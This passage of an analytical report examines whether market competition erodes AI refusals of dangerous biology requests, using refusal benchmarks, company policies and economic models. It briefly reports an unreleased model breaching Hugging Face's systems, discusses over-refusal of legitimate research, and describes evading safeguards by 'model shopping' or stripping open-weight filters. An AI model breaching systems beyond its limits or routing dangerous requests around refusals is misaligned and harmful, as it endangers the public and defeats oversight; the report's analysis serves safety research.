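Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. The latest version found, 3.4, is dated 8 July 2026 and still includes the appendix on competitors.

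Both policies show that competition can weaken a safety commitment, and the evidence of cause is better than in any benchmark because the companies give the reason themselves. But neither change was a decision to refuse fewer biology questions. OpenAI may never have used the permission its clause gives. Anthropic's old pledge was about whether to keep developing more powerful models, and less than four months after dropping it, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

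### Selling fewer refusals

Providers also advertise how rarely they refuse, as Anthropic did with its August update to Fable 5. According to SecureBio, Anthropic said in its 9 November model card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives since Fable 5.1. The jump in Opus 5.5's score a few days earlier is consistent with that claim.

Such announcements are about harmless questions that were refused by mistake. A company can boast of answering more of these, but it would be foolish to advertise that it also answers more of the dangerous ones. If safeguards do weaken, customers are therefore likely to hear only about the harmless questions. The Opus 5.5 result is useful because SecureBio measured responses to both kinds.

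Stricter safeguards are harder to sell. SecureBio reran the benchmark and found that Gemini's refusal rate had risen by 28 points in a few weeks, the largest change in either set of tests. SecureBio notes that Google's changes to its mental health safeguards had made headlines in the same period.

Public scores could change these incentives. Marshall and colleagues display scores for refusing dangerous prompts next to scores for answering harmless ones, hoping to reward companies that do well on both. If buyers considered both scores, providers would compete to make their filters more precise. But a busy researcher might look only at the score for harmless prompts, because it predicts whether the system will finish the job.

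### Commercial reasons to keep safeguards

A provider that loosens its safeguards gains a little revenue and takes on a small chance of an enormous loss. If its model contributed to an attack, the provider could face lawsuits or a forced shutdown and lose cautious customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that looser filters would earn a large provider an extra $20 million a year and raise the yearly chance of such an attack by one in 1,000. If the attack would cost the company $50 billion, then:

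expected loss = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The company would keep its filters for purely commercial reasons. But a start-up worth $500 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $500,000 a year, and even $2 million in extra sales would make loosening its filters profitable. Fear of liability should therefore restrain large, established companies more than small ones, though it has little effect on either if investigators cannot trace an attack to the model the attacker used.

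Under its clause on rivals, OpenAI asks whether loosening its safeguards would make the world more dangerous, and a permissive rival can make the answer no. A court or a newspaper would instead ask whose model the attacker used, so a company concerned about liability or reputation has a reason to stay strict even when the same help is available elsewhere.

Governments add pressure too, and an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 18 days. An incident and a written policy can also work together, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites an incident in which one of the company's unreleased models breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. It also cites preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's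 Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused part of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had shown how urgent they were.

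The delays continued into the autumn, when OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledged that the company's safety requirements slow releases. These delays had commercial costs, which a company concerned only with market share would have tried to avoid. But they were mainly over cybersecurity and models acting outside their limits, so they show that OpenAI will accept commercial costs for safety, but not how it treats biology questions.

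A closer example comes from outside testing in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing that began on 26 October, about three weeks before the model's release. OpenAI supplied versions with different safeguards switched off so SecureBio could examine each layer separately. With the biology filters off, an early version rarely refused one kind of dangerous request that earlier OpenAI models had always refused in the same test.

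SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the new version refused every request in that test even with the filters off. The public release followed on 17 November. Versions with all safeguards on had blocked these requests throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if someone had got around the filters or OpenAI had turned them off for a trusted customer.

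OpenAI therefore strengthened a safeguard that ordinary customers would never have noticed, and competition did not prevent it from doing so shortly before a major launch. But OpenAI had invited the test and made the fix within about a week, so we cannot infer from this case what the company would have done if a fix had required months of delay.

Nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that OpenAI weakened the model deliberately. If a refusal can disappear unintentionally between versions, some of the declines in BioTIER may have had nothing to do with customers.

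## When does competition drive restraint out, and when can it persist?

Restrained systems lose ground when their refusals of legitimate work outweigh their advantages in quality and trust. Even a small, constant disadvantage can shrink them from most of the market to a minority within ten years. But both restrained and permissive systems can survive if refusals hinder some users more than others. Several published models also suggest that competition can weaken safeguards even when no developer wants this. Most of these models omit that, in biology, researchers who choose a permissive system rarely suffer when someone else misuses it, which strengthens the concern.

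### A model with two kinds of system

Suppose a market contains only restrained and permissive systems, and users judge each by its appeal:

appeal = quality − cost of refusals to legitimate users + value of trust and legal safety

Quality includes speed and price. Trust and legal safety matter most to institutional buyers such as hospitals. Refusing dangerous requests does not affect sales, because too few people send them.

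Let *x* be the restrained systems' share of use, *R* their appeal and *P* the appeal of the permissive ones. Biologists describe how a variant spreads through a population with the replicator equation:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*R* − average appeal)

In words, a type gains share in proportion to the share it already has and to how far its appeal exceeds the market average. That average is *xR* + (1 − *x*)*P*. Subtracting it from *R* leaves (1 − *x*)(*R* − *P*), so:

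d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*R* − *P*)

While both types are in use, *x* and 1 − *x* are positive, and the direction of change depends only on *R* − *P*. Restrained systems therefore lose share when:

extra cost of refusals > quality lead + extra value of trust

Each term compares the restrained type with the permissive one.

The odds, *x*/(1 − *x*), are easier to follow than the share, because a constant gap in appeal changes them by the same percentage every quarter. Let one point of appeal be worth 1% a quarter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two types are equally good, that refusals cost users of restrained systems 8 points more, and that trust gives 3 points back. The odds then shrink by 5% a quarter. If restrained systems start with 80% of use, their odds are 4 to 1:

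- After one quarter: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, a share of about 79%.
- After five years: 4 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1.43, a share of about 59%.
- After ten years: 4 × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.51, a share of about 34%.

The first quarter's loss is less than one percentage point, which a provider could easily dismiss as noise. Permissive systems take the lead after nearly seven years.

If restrained systems refuse 90% of dangerous requests and permissive ones 10%, the usage-weighted refusal rate falls from 74% to 57% after five years and 37% after ten. The decline comes entirely from usage shifting to permissive systems. No system changes its behaviour, so the lowest refusal rate of any system stays at 10%.

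### Changing the assumptions

A lasting 7-point quality lead would turn the 5-point disadvantage into a 2-point advantage, and the restrained share would grow to 86% in five years. If the lead instead shrank by a point a year, the share would rise from 80% to 82%, return to 80% by the end of year five and fall to 62% by year ten. Someone who compared only the start with the end of year five would conclude that refusals had no effect on the market.

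The constant gap also treats all users alike, which means that one type eventually takes almost everything. Real users differ in how much of their work a strict system refuses. If the users who suffer most leave first, those who remain mind refusals less, and the gap narrows. Suppose it follows this rule, in points:

*R* − *P* = 15 − 25*x*

At a share of 80%, the gap is −5, as before. At 60% it is zero, and the decline stops. Below 60% the restrained type would be more attractive and would recover. Both types therefore persist, because about 60% of use comes from people who are better off with the strict system.

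Research gains could have the opposite effect. Laboratories with permissive systems might finish more experiments, and their providers could use the resulting data to build better tools. If the disadvantage starts at 5 points and grows by one point a year, the restrained share falls to 48% after five years and 7% after ten. The disadvantage would grow this way only if the gains stayed with permissive laboratories and their providers. Published results help everyone, including restrained providers, which can train their next models on the same papers.

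| Assumption | Start | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5-point disadvantage | 80% | 59% | 34% |
| Lasting 7-point quality lead | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| 7-point lead that shrinks by a point a year | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Users with different needs | 80% | 67% | 62% |
| Disadvantage that grows by a point a year | 80% | 48% | 7% |

Two of these markets reach 62% in year ten, but one has almost stopped changing, while the odds in the other are still falling by 5% every quarter.

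So far, no provider has changed its safeguards. Whether one does may depend on how much of its revenue comes from biology. Suppose a general provider earns $10 billion a year, 3% of it from biologists, and could earn a fifth more from them by loosening its filters. It would gain $60 million a year, but it would lose $97 million if 1% of its other customers left because they trusted it less. A company that sold only to biologists would have no other business to protect, so loosening would look much more attractive.

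This gives general providers a reason to keep their safeguards, but also a reason to neglect the biologists who complain about them. A provider can keep an overly broad filter for years because losing the customers it drives away barely affects its finances. The provider stays as restrained as before, but the usage-weighted restraint of the biology market declines as those customers leave.

### A race between developers

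The replicator model follows users. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead model how much safety developers choose when each wants to finish first. They describe a race to build the first transformative AI but intend the model to apply to other technology races.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

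Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e*. In return it accepts an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. At equilibrium, the gain equals the cost:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skimping on safety helps less when talent decides the race.

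Knowledge also raises the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and a close rival pushes it down. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *μ* = 2 and full enmity:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% |
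| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity would reduce the 60% to 20%. Extra teams do not always add danger, though, because when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins.

Public leaderboards give AI companies much of the information that is dangerous in this model. But the second-best seller of research assistants still has customers, who choose again every month, while the model describes a single race with one winner. Armstrong and colleagues note that they give all teams the same enmity and do not model how the teams reach equilibrium. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenters suggested that developers may need some safety for their systems to work at all, and that the model should include a government regulator.

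Two further differences matter for biology. In the race model, less safety always means more speed, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 sooner by blocking almost all biology. This makes the model too pessimistic about biology. The model is also too optimistic, because a team in it loses everything in a disaster, while a company whose system helped to start a pandemic would bear only a small part of the harm.

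### Selection that nobody directs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that developers make calculated choices. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI research systems seem to meet all three, because they refuse at different rates, new versions build on old ones, and users prefer some to others.

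Hendrycks also cites the Price equation. The earlier example of a market with five systems separated the effect of users switching systems from the effect of the systems themselves changing, and the Price equation is a general form of that split.

His argument about constraints applies most directly to refusals. A company AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. The second may nearly always obey the law, but it does better on the rare occasions when breaking it is profitable. Similarly, a permissive research system can complete every task that an equally capable restrained one can, plus those the restrained one refuses. In this account, restraint survives only if somebody rewards it or penalises its absence.

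Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks, which are much harder to inspect. That change reduced transparency, but the largest American companies' newer models refuse dangerous biology questions more often than their older ones.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* focuses on the process that connects systems rather than on individual systems. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away.

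Critch tells several versions of a story in which companies automate until people lose control of the economy. The versions differ in whether companies automate management or engineering first, and in whether banks lag or automate too. Competitive pressure to produce leads to the same result each time, because any company or country that holds back falls behind. He concludes that making individual AI systems safe may not be enough unless somebody also reduces that pressure or changes how companies interact.

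For refusals, this means that persuading one provider to stay strict could merely send its customers to another. But a sceptic can ask why companies and AI systems that serve their owners well would continue towards an outcome that ruins those owners, when they could negotiate a way out. Critch's stories depend on their failing to do so for years. The argument about refusals assumes much less, because a biologist who moves one blocked task to another system harms nobody and has nothing to negotiate about. Critch also accepts that competition can raise standards in some industries, so competition alone does not determine whether they rise or fall.

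### Adding regulators to the game

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread when players copy the more successful ones. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by The Anh Han and co-authors, applies it to three groups. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it trustworthy, and regulators decide whether to do their job properly. Users who don't adopt the system neither gain nor lose anything.

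Regulation works in two versions of the game. In the first, governments recognise and reward good regulators, and some trustworthy development evolves as long as the system is not too risky for users. In the second, users trust a system only when its regulator is effective, which produces good regulation and trustworthy systems if regulating does not cost too much.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) replaced the equations with language models playing the three roles, and the second solution worked less well. Conditional trust seemed to encourage developers and regulators to defect, and the simulated users tended not to trust them in the end. Language models playing a game are weak evidence about real companies, but the result suggests that the solution's success depends on how the players behave.

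Much of this work also treats trust as a single decision, even though people use the same system many times. *Trust or Check?* (2026) allows repeated use and defines trust as checking less often. Easy checks give developers a reason to behave well and help users decide how much to trust them. Without them, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users.

Making systems easier to check would not solve the biology problem. Users in these games have a selfish reason to avoid an unsafe system, but in biology the risk falls mainly on other people. A virologist choosing an assistant might check carefully that its protocols are correct and never ask what it tells strangers. She could even prefer a system that gives strangers dangerous information, since it is less likely to refuse her. Discerning users would sustain restraint in biology only if they cared about harm to third parties, or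 if a university or insurer made them care.

### How far does the comparison with evolution hold?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. They argue that natural selection produces selfish creatures when it is blind. Breeders choose with a purpose, and they have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing. Today's AI systems resemble dogs in that people decide which ones to develop, release and discard.

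This is a serious objection to Hendrycks's prediction of power-hungry AI, but it is weaker against the claim about refusals, which doesn't depend on selection being blind. Researchers want finished analyses and choose systems that deliver them, so they can deliberately select against refusals. Boudry and Friederich similarly warn that a domesticated system is not necessarily safe, because people sometimes breed dogs to fight.

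Markets also differ from most biology because a company can deliberately copy an idea from any competitor, whereas animals inherit mainly from their parents. In the replicator model, a restrained system can only lose users to a permissive one. A real provider could instead loosen its own filter within weeks, or adopt a rival's more accurate one. Copying therefore speeds up change without favouring either restraint or permissiveness.

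Providers can also foresee where repeated loosening would lead, but foresight alone does not prevent it. The teams in the race model understand their situation perfectly and still take the risk. Providers would need a way to act together, and Hendrycks agrees that enough coordination could stop competition from selecting for dangerous traits.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to show that competitive industries can become safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and a lapse can ruin them. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But passengers have a self-interested reason to choose a safe airline because their own lives are at risk, whereas a biologist who chooses a permissive AI system usually puts other people's lives at risk.

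Nuclear power is the closer comparison, because accidents can harm people who never bought the electricity. Its safety improved over decades under strict regulation, although critics had predicted that competition between suppliers would erode standards. Some analysts now argue that the rules became excessive and held back a clean source of energy, and biologists make a similar complaint about AI filters. But reactor regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI can cause harm in far more ways, as Boudry and Friederich concede.

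The dispute continued in 2026, after the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about AI systems that evolve. They objected that when anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, the result looks more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding, even if the breeders are many and have different tastes, as dog breeders do. He argued that their variety makes it less likely that one dangerous type will take over.

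For refusals, Boudry's account resembles the market in which both types persist. Users who want restrained systems would still have them, but an attacker may need only one capable permissive system.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and that ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a rare catastrophic failure. Any buyer of AI faces the same difficulty. A laboratory comparing AI research assistants sees every refusal of its own questions but almost never sees how each system responds to a terrorist's. It could therefore select against restraint unintentionally by choosing the system that refuses it least.

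### When AI systems choose which AI systems to use

The pressure could change if people stop choosing between research systems themselves. For example, a laboratory might use an AI manager to split projects into tasks and assign each task to a system. One of those systems might be capable of running whole projects but decline certain lines of inquiry, such as how a virus might spread more easily between people. Unlike a fixed rule that sends refused requests to a backup, the manager learns from results. If the research system declined often enough, the manager would stop sending it tasks.

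Automated choice would speed up selection, which, as Hendrycks stresses, depends on the number of generations and not on the time they take. If the odds shrink by 5% a round, the restrained share falls from 80% to half after 27 rounds. That takes nearly seven years with one round a quarter and less than a month with one a day. Habit and slow institutional approvals now keep some researchers with a strict provider, but they might hardly delay an automated manager that could already send work to several systems.

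The manager's goal matters more than its speed. Boudry discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that repeatedly modifies AI coding agents and keeps the versions that do well on programming tests. He considers this domestication because people chose the tests. But people could also score a laboratory manager by the number of experiments it completes. Every refusal by a research system would lower the manager's score, so it would learn to avoid strict systems even though people chose how to score it. The value of trust would disappear from the appeal equation unless someone included it in the score.

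A manager could also protect restraint better than a person does. It could recognise that a refusal contains a warning, ask a human to review the project and decline to send the task elsewhere. If most managers behaved this way, one system's refusal would influence the others. Boudry and Friederich argue that even AI systems directing their own development would select with foresight rather than blindly. The outcome would then depend on those systems' goals, and foresight could equally help a manager that prioritised output above everything else.

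The effect of a strict system's refusals would depend on how far it leads its rivals. If no other system could do the work, a refusal would end that line of research or delay it for years, but if several could, it would only change which system did it. A large lead would therefore make restraint effective, but it would also make mistaken refusals very harmful. If the system declined a promising vaccine project because it looked like weapons research, competition from a permissive rival would correct the error, but that competition would also make correct refusals less effective.

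People might not notice when control over these choices passes to machines. Müller and colleagues distinguish settings where humans control the breeding of AI from open ecosystems where they do not. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, reply that regulators cannot use this distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For research systems, one could measure how often no person reviews the choice of model, and how often refusals count against a system in those unreviewed choices.

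### The quantities that decide the outcome

Predicting whether restraint will last requires more than one quantity. The gap in appeal between systems that refuse inquiries and those that don't determines whether restraint is becoming more or less common today, while the other quantities determine whether that trend will continue.

| Quantity | Restraint tends to persist if | Restraint tends to decline if |
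|---|---|---|
| Gap in appeal | Quality and trust outweigh the cost of refusals | Refusals cost more |
| Response of the gap to falling share | It narrows as frustrated users leave | It stays constant or widens |
| Research gains | They spread to every provider | They stay with permissive systems and their users |
| Biology's share of a provider's revenue | It is small, and other customers value caution | It is large |
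| Who pays for misuse | Providers and buyers bear much of the cost | Strangers bear nearly all of it |
| Goals of automated choosers | They reward justified refusals | They reward only finished work |

Researchers have little direct data on any of these for scientific use.

The second row would be especially hard to judge early. The three invented markets that begin with a 5-point disadvantage differ in whether the gap then stays constant, narrows or widens. After one year, the restrained share is between 76% and 77% in all three, and after two years the shares are still only about two points apart. By year ten, they are 34%, 62% and 7%, respectively.

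## Does one permissive system cancel the restraint of the others?

A determined attacker needs only one capable system that answers, so a single permissive system can undo most of the others' restraint, up to the limit of its own ability. The most permissive systems tend to be open-weight models, and the best of these are about four months behind the best closed models, whose parameters are private. Leading systems that refuse can therefore keep their newest abilities out of an attacker's reach for a time. Refusing still protects the public, but less than a provider's own refusal rate suggests.

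### What an average hides

If nine of ten equally capable systems refuse 99% of dangerous requests and the tenth refuses 5%, the average refusal rate is 89.6%. Someone who puts a dangerous question to one of them at random has about a 10% chance of an answer. Someone who tries all ten has a 95% chance, but without the tenth system, that chance would be under 9%.

Weighting the average by use makes it even less informative about this second person. If the tenth system had only 1% of the market, the weighted average would be 98%, but anyone willing to look for that system could still find it.

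A permissive system's market share matters to a determined attacker only indirectly. Researchers who switch to the system give its developer money and a reason to build a better one, which the attacker could then use.

### Combining 52 models

Marshall and colleagues tested how much a person could gain by "model shopping" on the 398 BioTIER prompts that systems should refuse for general users. They counted a model as refusing a prompt if it did so in at least seven of ten attempts. The least restrained of the 52 models answered 379 prompts by itself, or 95%. Two models together answered 384, and six together answered 388. All 52 models refused the remaining ten prompts.

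Combining models added little because their refusals mostly overlap. A stricter model tends to refuse nearly everything a looser one refuses, and more, so the loosest model already answers almost every prompt that any of the others would answer.

The four leading closed models that the team retested in July overlapped less. Together they answered about 60% of the prompts. The strictest added nothing, but using the other three together increased the number of answered prompts by 9.3% compared with using one of them alone. Trying several models would therefore matter more if the most permissive ones disappeared.

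The 95% figure exaggerates the problem in one respect. The panel includes models dating back to 2022, and Marshall and colleagues found that those with the lowest refusal rates were almost all older, smaller or open-weight. A weak model may answer a dangerous question wrongly. An attacker would want the most permissive of the models good enough to help, and BioTIER doesn't measure which models are good enough.

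### Do newer open-weight models refuse more?

The strictest open-weight model in the panel, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the dangerous prompts, about half the rate of the strictest closed models. It was also far from the most capable, scoring about 11 points lower on an index of general ability than an open-weight model that another company released eight months later.

Newer open models refuse more dangerous prompts, though the improvement is smaller than it first appears. The company Reflection ran BioTIER itself on Beam, its first open-weight model. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, refused 77.1%.

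However, gpt-oss-120b scored 61.3% in the same test, 14 points more than Marshall and colleagues had found. Both teams used panels of three language models to identify refusals, but the panels differed, and Reflection's included gpt-oss-120b itself. The teams also handled empty answers differently. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable. In Reflection's test, Beam was only about 3 points stricter than gpt-oss-120b, and Muse Glimmer was about 16 points stricter.

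The other ten open-weight models in Reflection's comparison had refusal rates of 35.9% or less. Someone looking for a permissive system would choose one of those, so the stricter models offer little protection against that person.

These scores also measure each model as its developer released it. RAND, an American policy research organisation, found that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was easy and cheap.

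*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public. A developer who regrets an open release can make the next version stricter, but the old one stays in circulation. By contrast, when Google tightened Gemini's safeguards between May and July, the change applied to everyone who used the service.

Few developers test for these problems before they release a model. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

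### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag may be longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that the leading open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag there would become seven or eight months. But the post warns that some outside services may run open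 models badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

None of these figures measures the lag in biology. Reflection gave 13 open models the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of 100 questions about practical laboratory work with pathogens that could be used as weapons. Every model scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, even though the experts answered only questions suited to their own fields. Answering questions is easier than doing the laboratory work, but these scores make it hard to dismiss open models as lacking the knowledge to matter.

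### The unilateralist's curse

A permissive system can appear even if nearly every developer is cautious. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine several well-meaning actors, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. The step happens if even one actor decides in favour, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is the one most likely to be too high. This resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the item.

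Suppose that *n* providers decide independently, and that each has a chance *p* of releasing a permissive system when it should not. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

chance that at least one releases = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten providers each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs, and so the group fails, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%. To bring the group's risk below 10%, each provider would need an error rate of about 1%.

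Permissive systems already exist, so the calculation is most useful each time models become able to give a new kind of dangerous help. Every developer whose models reach that level has to decide whether to release a system that gives it.

Real providers do not decide independently, because they hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same evaluations and watch what their rivals sell. The table compares three ways the ten providers might decide. In the third, each provider that initially held back has a 30% chance of copying the first release.

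| How the providers decide | Chance that at least one releases | Average number that release |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 65% | 1.0 |
| All follow one shared rule, which is wrong 10% of the time | 10% | 1.0 |
| Each independently, then some copy the first release | 65% | 2.7 |

A shared rule makes a permissive release much less likely. The average number of releases stays the same because, when the rule is wrong, all ten providers make the mistake together. Imitation leaves the chance of a first release at 65% but makes it much more likely that several permissive systems will follow. Providers can also imitate restraint, which would lower the chance of a first release.

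BioTIER documents a mistake that many providers share. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that topic. Marshall and colleagues favour a common minimum standard, but they acknowledge that uniform safeguards could create more shared blind spots.

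Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that an actor in this position should consider the others' judgement. If nine competent developers have looked at similar evidence and held back, the tenth should suspect that its own estimate is too optimistic. A company might instead see a chance to win over the biologists its nine stricter rivals have frustrated. The original argument assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and that any errors are honest. Where a release would also make money, estimates are likely to lean towards releasing, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

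### Is refusal pointless if others answer?

The case for this conclusion rests on marginal risk, the danger that one system adds when the others already exist. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a strict system prevents very little harm, while its false positives still waste scientists' time and money. Even SecureBio, which wants stronger safeguards, writes that the best ones offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive open models are freely available. The researcher on the Lassa vaccine project reached much the same conclusion after getting help from DeepSeek.

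Companies use this reasoning too. OpenAI's clause on rivals depends on it, and Reflection justified releasing Beam partly by finding that the model added no material risk beyond what comparable open-weight models already posed.

The argument is persuasive for knowledge that many capable systems already explain correctly, because one more refusal then stops hardly anyone. But a permissive alternative reduces the harm refusals do as well as their benefit, because scientists can use it too. Constantinides and Quick replaced a refused answer for less than a dollar. The alternative shifts the balance against refusing only if legitimate users find it harder to switch than attackers do. This is quite likely, since attackers don't need an institution's approval.

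Marshall and colleagues count a wrong or incomplete answer the same as a correct one if it attempts the substance of the request. They describe the result as an upper limit on access to information, not a measure of real help.

Reflection's trial with human participants shows how much a model's benchmark results can differ from what people achieve with it. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a pandemic virus. Ten used an early version of Beam, and ten used a rival open-weight model. Both models had beaten the expert benchmark on questions about pathogens, but when an expert graded the plans, nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using the other model.

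Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it had no group working without AI and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. One person using the rival model scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. One success among ten people is weak evidence about the average novice, but it is worrying because one successful attacker could be enough.

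Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. Even with a perfect plan, an attacker would have to obtain materials, then make, test and spread the biological agent.

This reply to the marginal-risk argument also weakens the case for some refusals, because if a permissive system's answers are of little use to an attacker, a strict system achieves little by withholding equally weak ones. Refusals do the most good when the help withheld is better than anything available elsewhere.

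Restraint is most likely to remain effective in the leading models. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find elsewhere, and a permissive model several months behind would not cancel the protection from withholding them. If every leading system were strict, attackers would be limited to the abilities models had several months earlier.

In practice the leading systems differ from one another. The four closed models that Marshall and colleagues retested in July answered about 60% of the dangerous prompts between them, so for some of these subjects an attacker would not have to wait for open models to catch up. The provider of a closed model still has some control after an answer gets through, because it can look for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and tighten the filter. None of this is possible when a model runs on an attacker's own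 computer.

The weakest-member argument also depends on attackers trying other systems after a refusal. Some people who ask a dangerous question will give up when refused, or will not know which systems are permissive. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Nobody knows how many would-be attackers would try a second system, so it is hard to say how much the stricter systems still protect against the less determined ones.

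### What a few months' delay is worth

A lag of four to eight months is short, but it recurs with each new ability that the leading models acquire first. It gives others time to learn what the ability makes possible and to strengthen defences outside the AI systems. Guerra's team at RAND proposes four layers of defence: control of dangerous information, control of materials (including checks on DNA orders), early detection of misuse, and a response fast enough to limit an attack and trace who was responsible. The prospect of being traced could deter some attackers.

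The layers multiply each other's effect. If an attack needed five steps, each with an even chance of success, about 3% of attempts would succeed. If AI help made one step certain, about 6% would succeed. The danger would double even though the other four obstacles were unchanged. Information can therefore be a small part of the work and still have a large effect on the risk.

Delay is also more useful before a dangerous threshold is crossed than after. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says AI's abilities in biology are advancing very fast but "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". If so, there is still time to build the other layers. But the delay helps only if governments and companies use it, and most of the layers would take much longer than four months to build from scratch.

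### When every provider makes the same argument

Judging a provider's refusals only by the protection they add is self-defeating when every provider does it. In a market with nine strict providers and one permissive one, all equally capable, each strict provider would see that its refusals add little protection and loosen its filter. All ten would then be permissive, although the nine might have preferred that everyone refuse.

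How much one provider's refusal protects the public depends on what the rest do. If an attacker tries every system, the refusal makes a difference only when the other nine refuse as well. The chance of this depends steeply on how reliable each of them is:

- If each refuses half the time, all nine refuse about 0.2% of the time.
- If each refuses 90% of the time, all nine refuse 39% of the time.
- If each refuses 99% of the time, all nine refuse 91% of the time.

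The calculation treats the nine decisions as independent. Overlapping refusals, like those in BioTIER, would raise the first two figures considerably, but the pattern would remain. A provider that cares about safety can reasonably conclude that refusing is a waste in a permissive market, while in a strict market its refusal would matter a great deal. Each situation therefore tends to sustain itself, and no single provider can move the market from permissive to strict.

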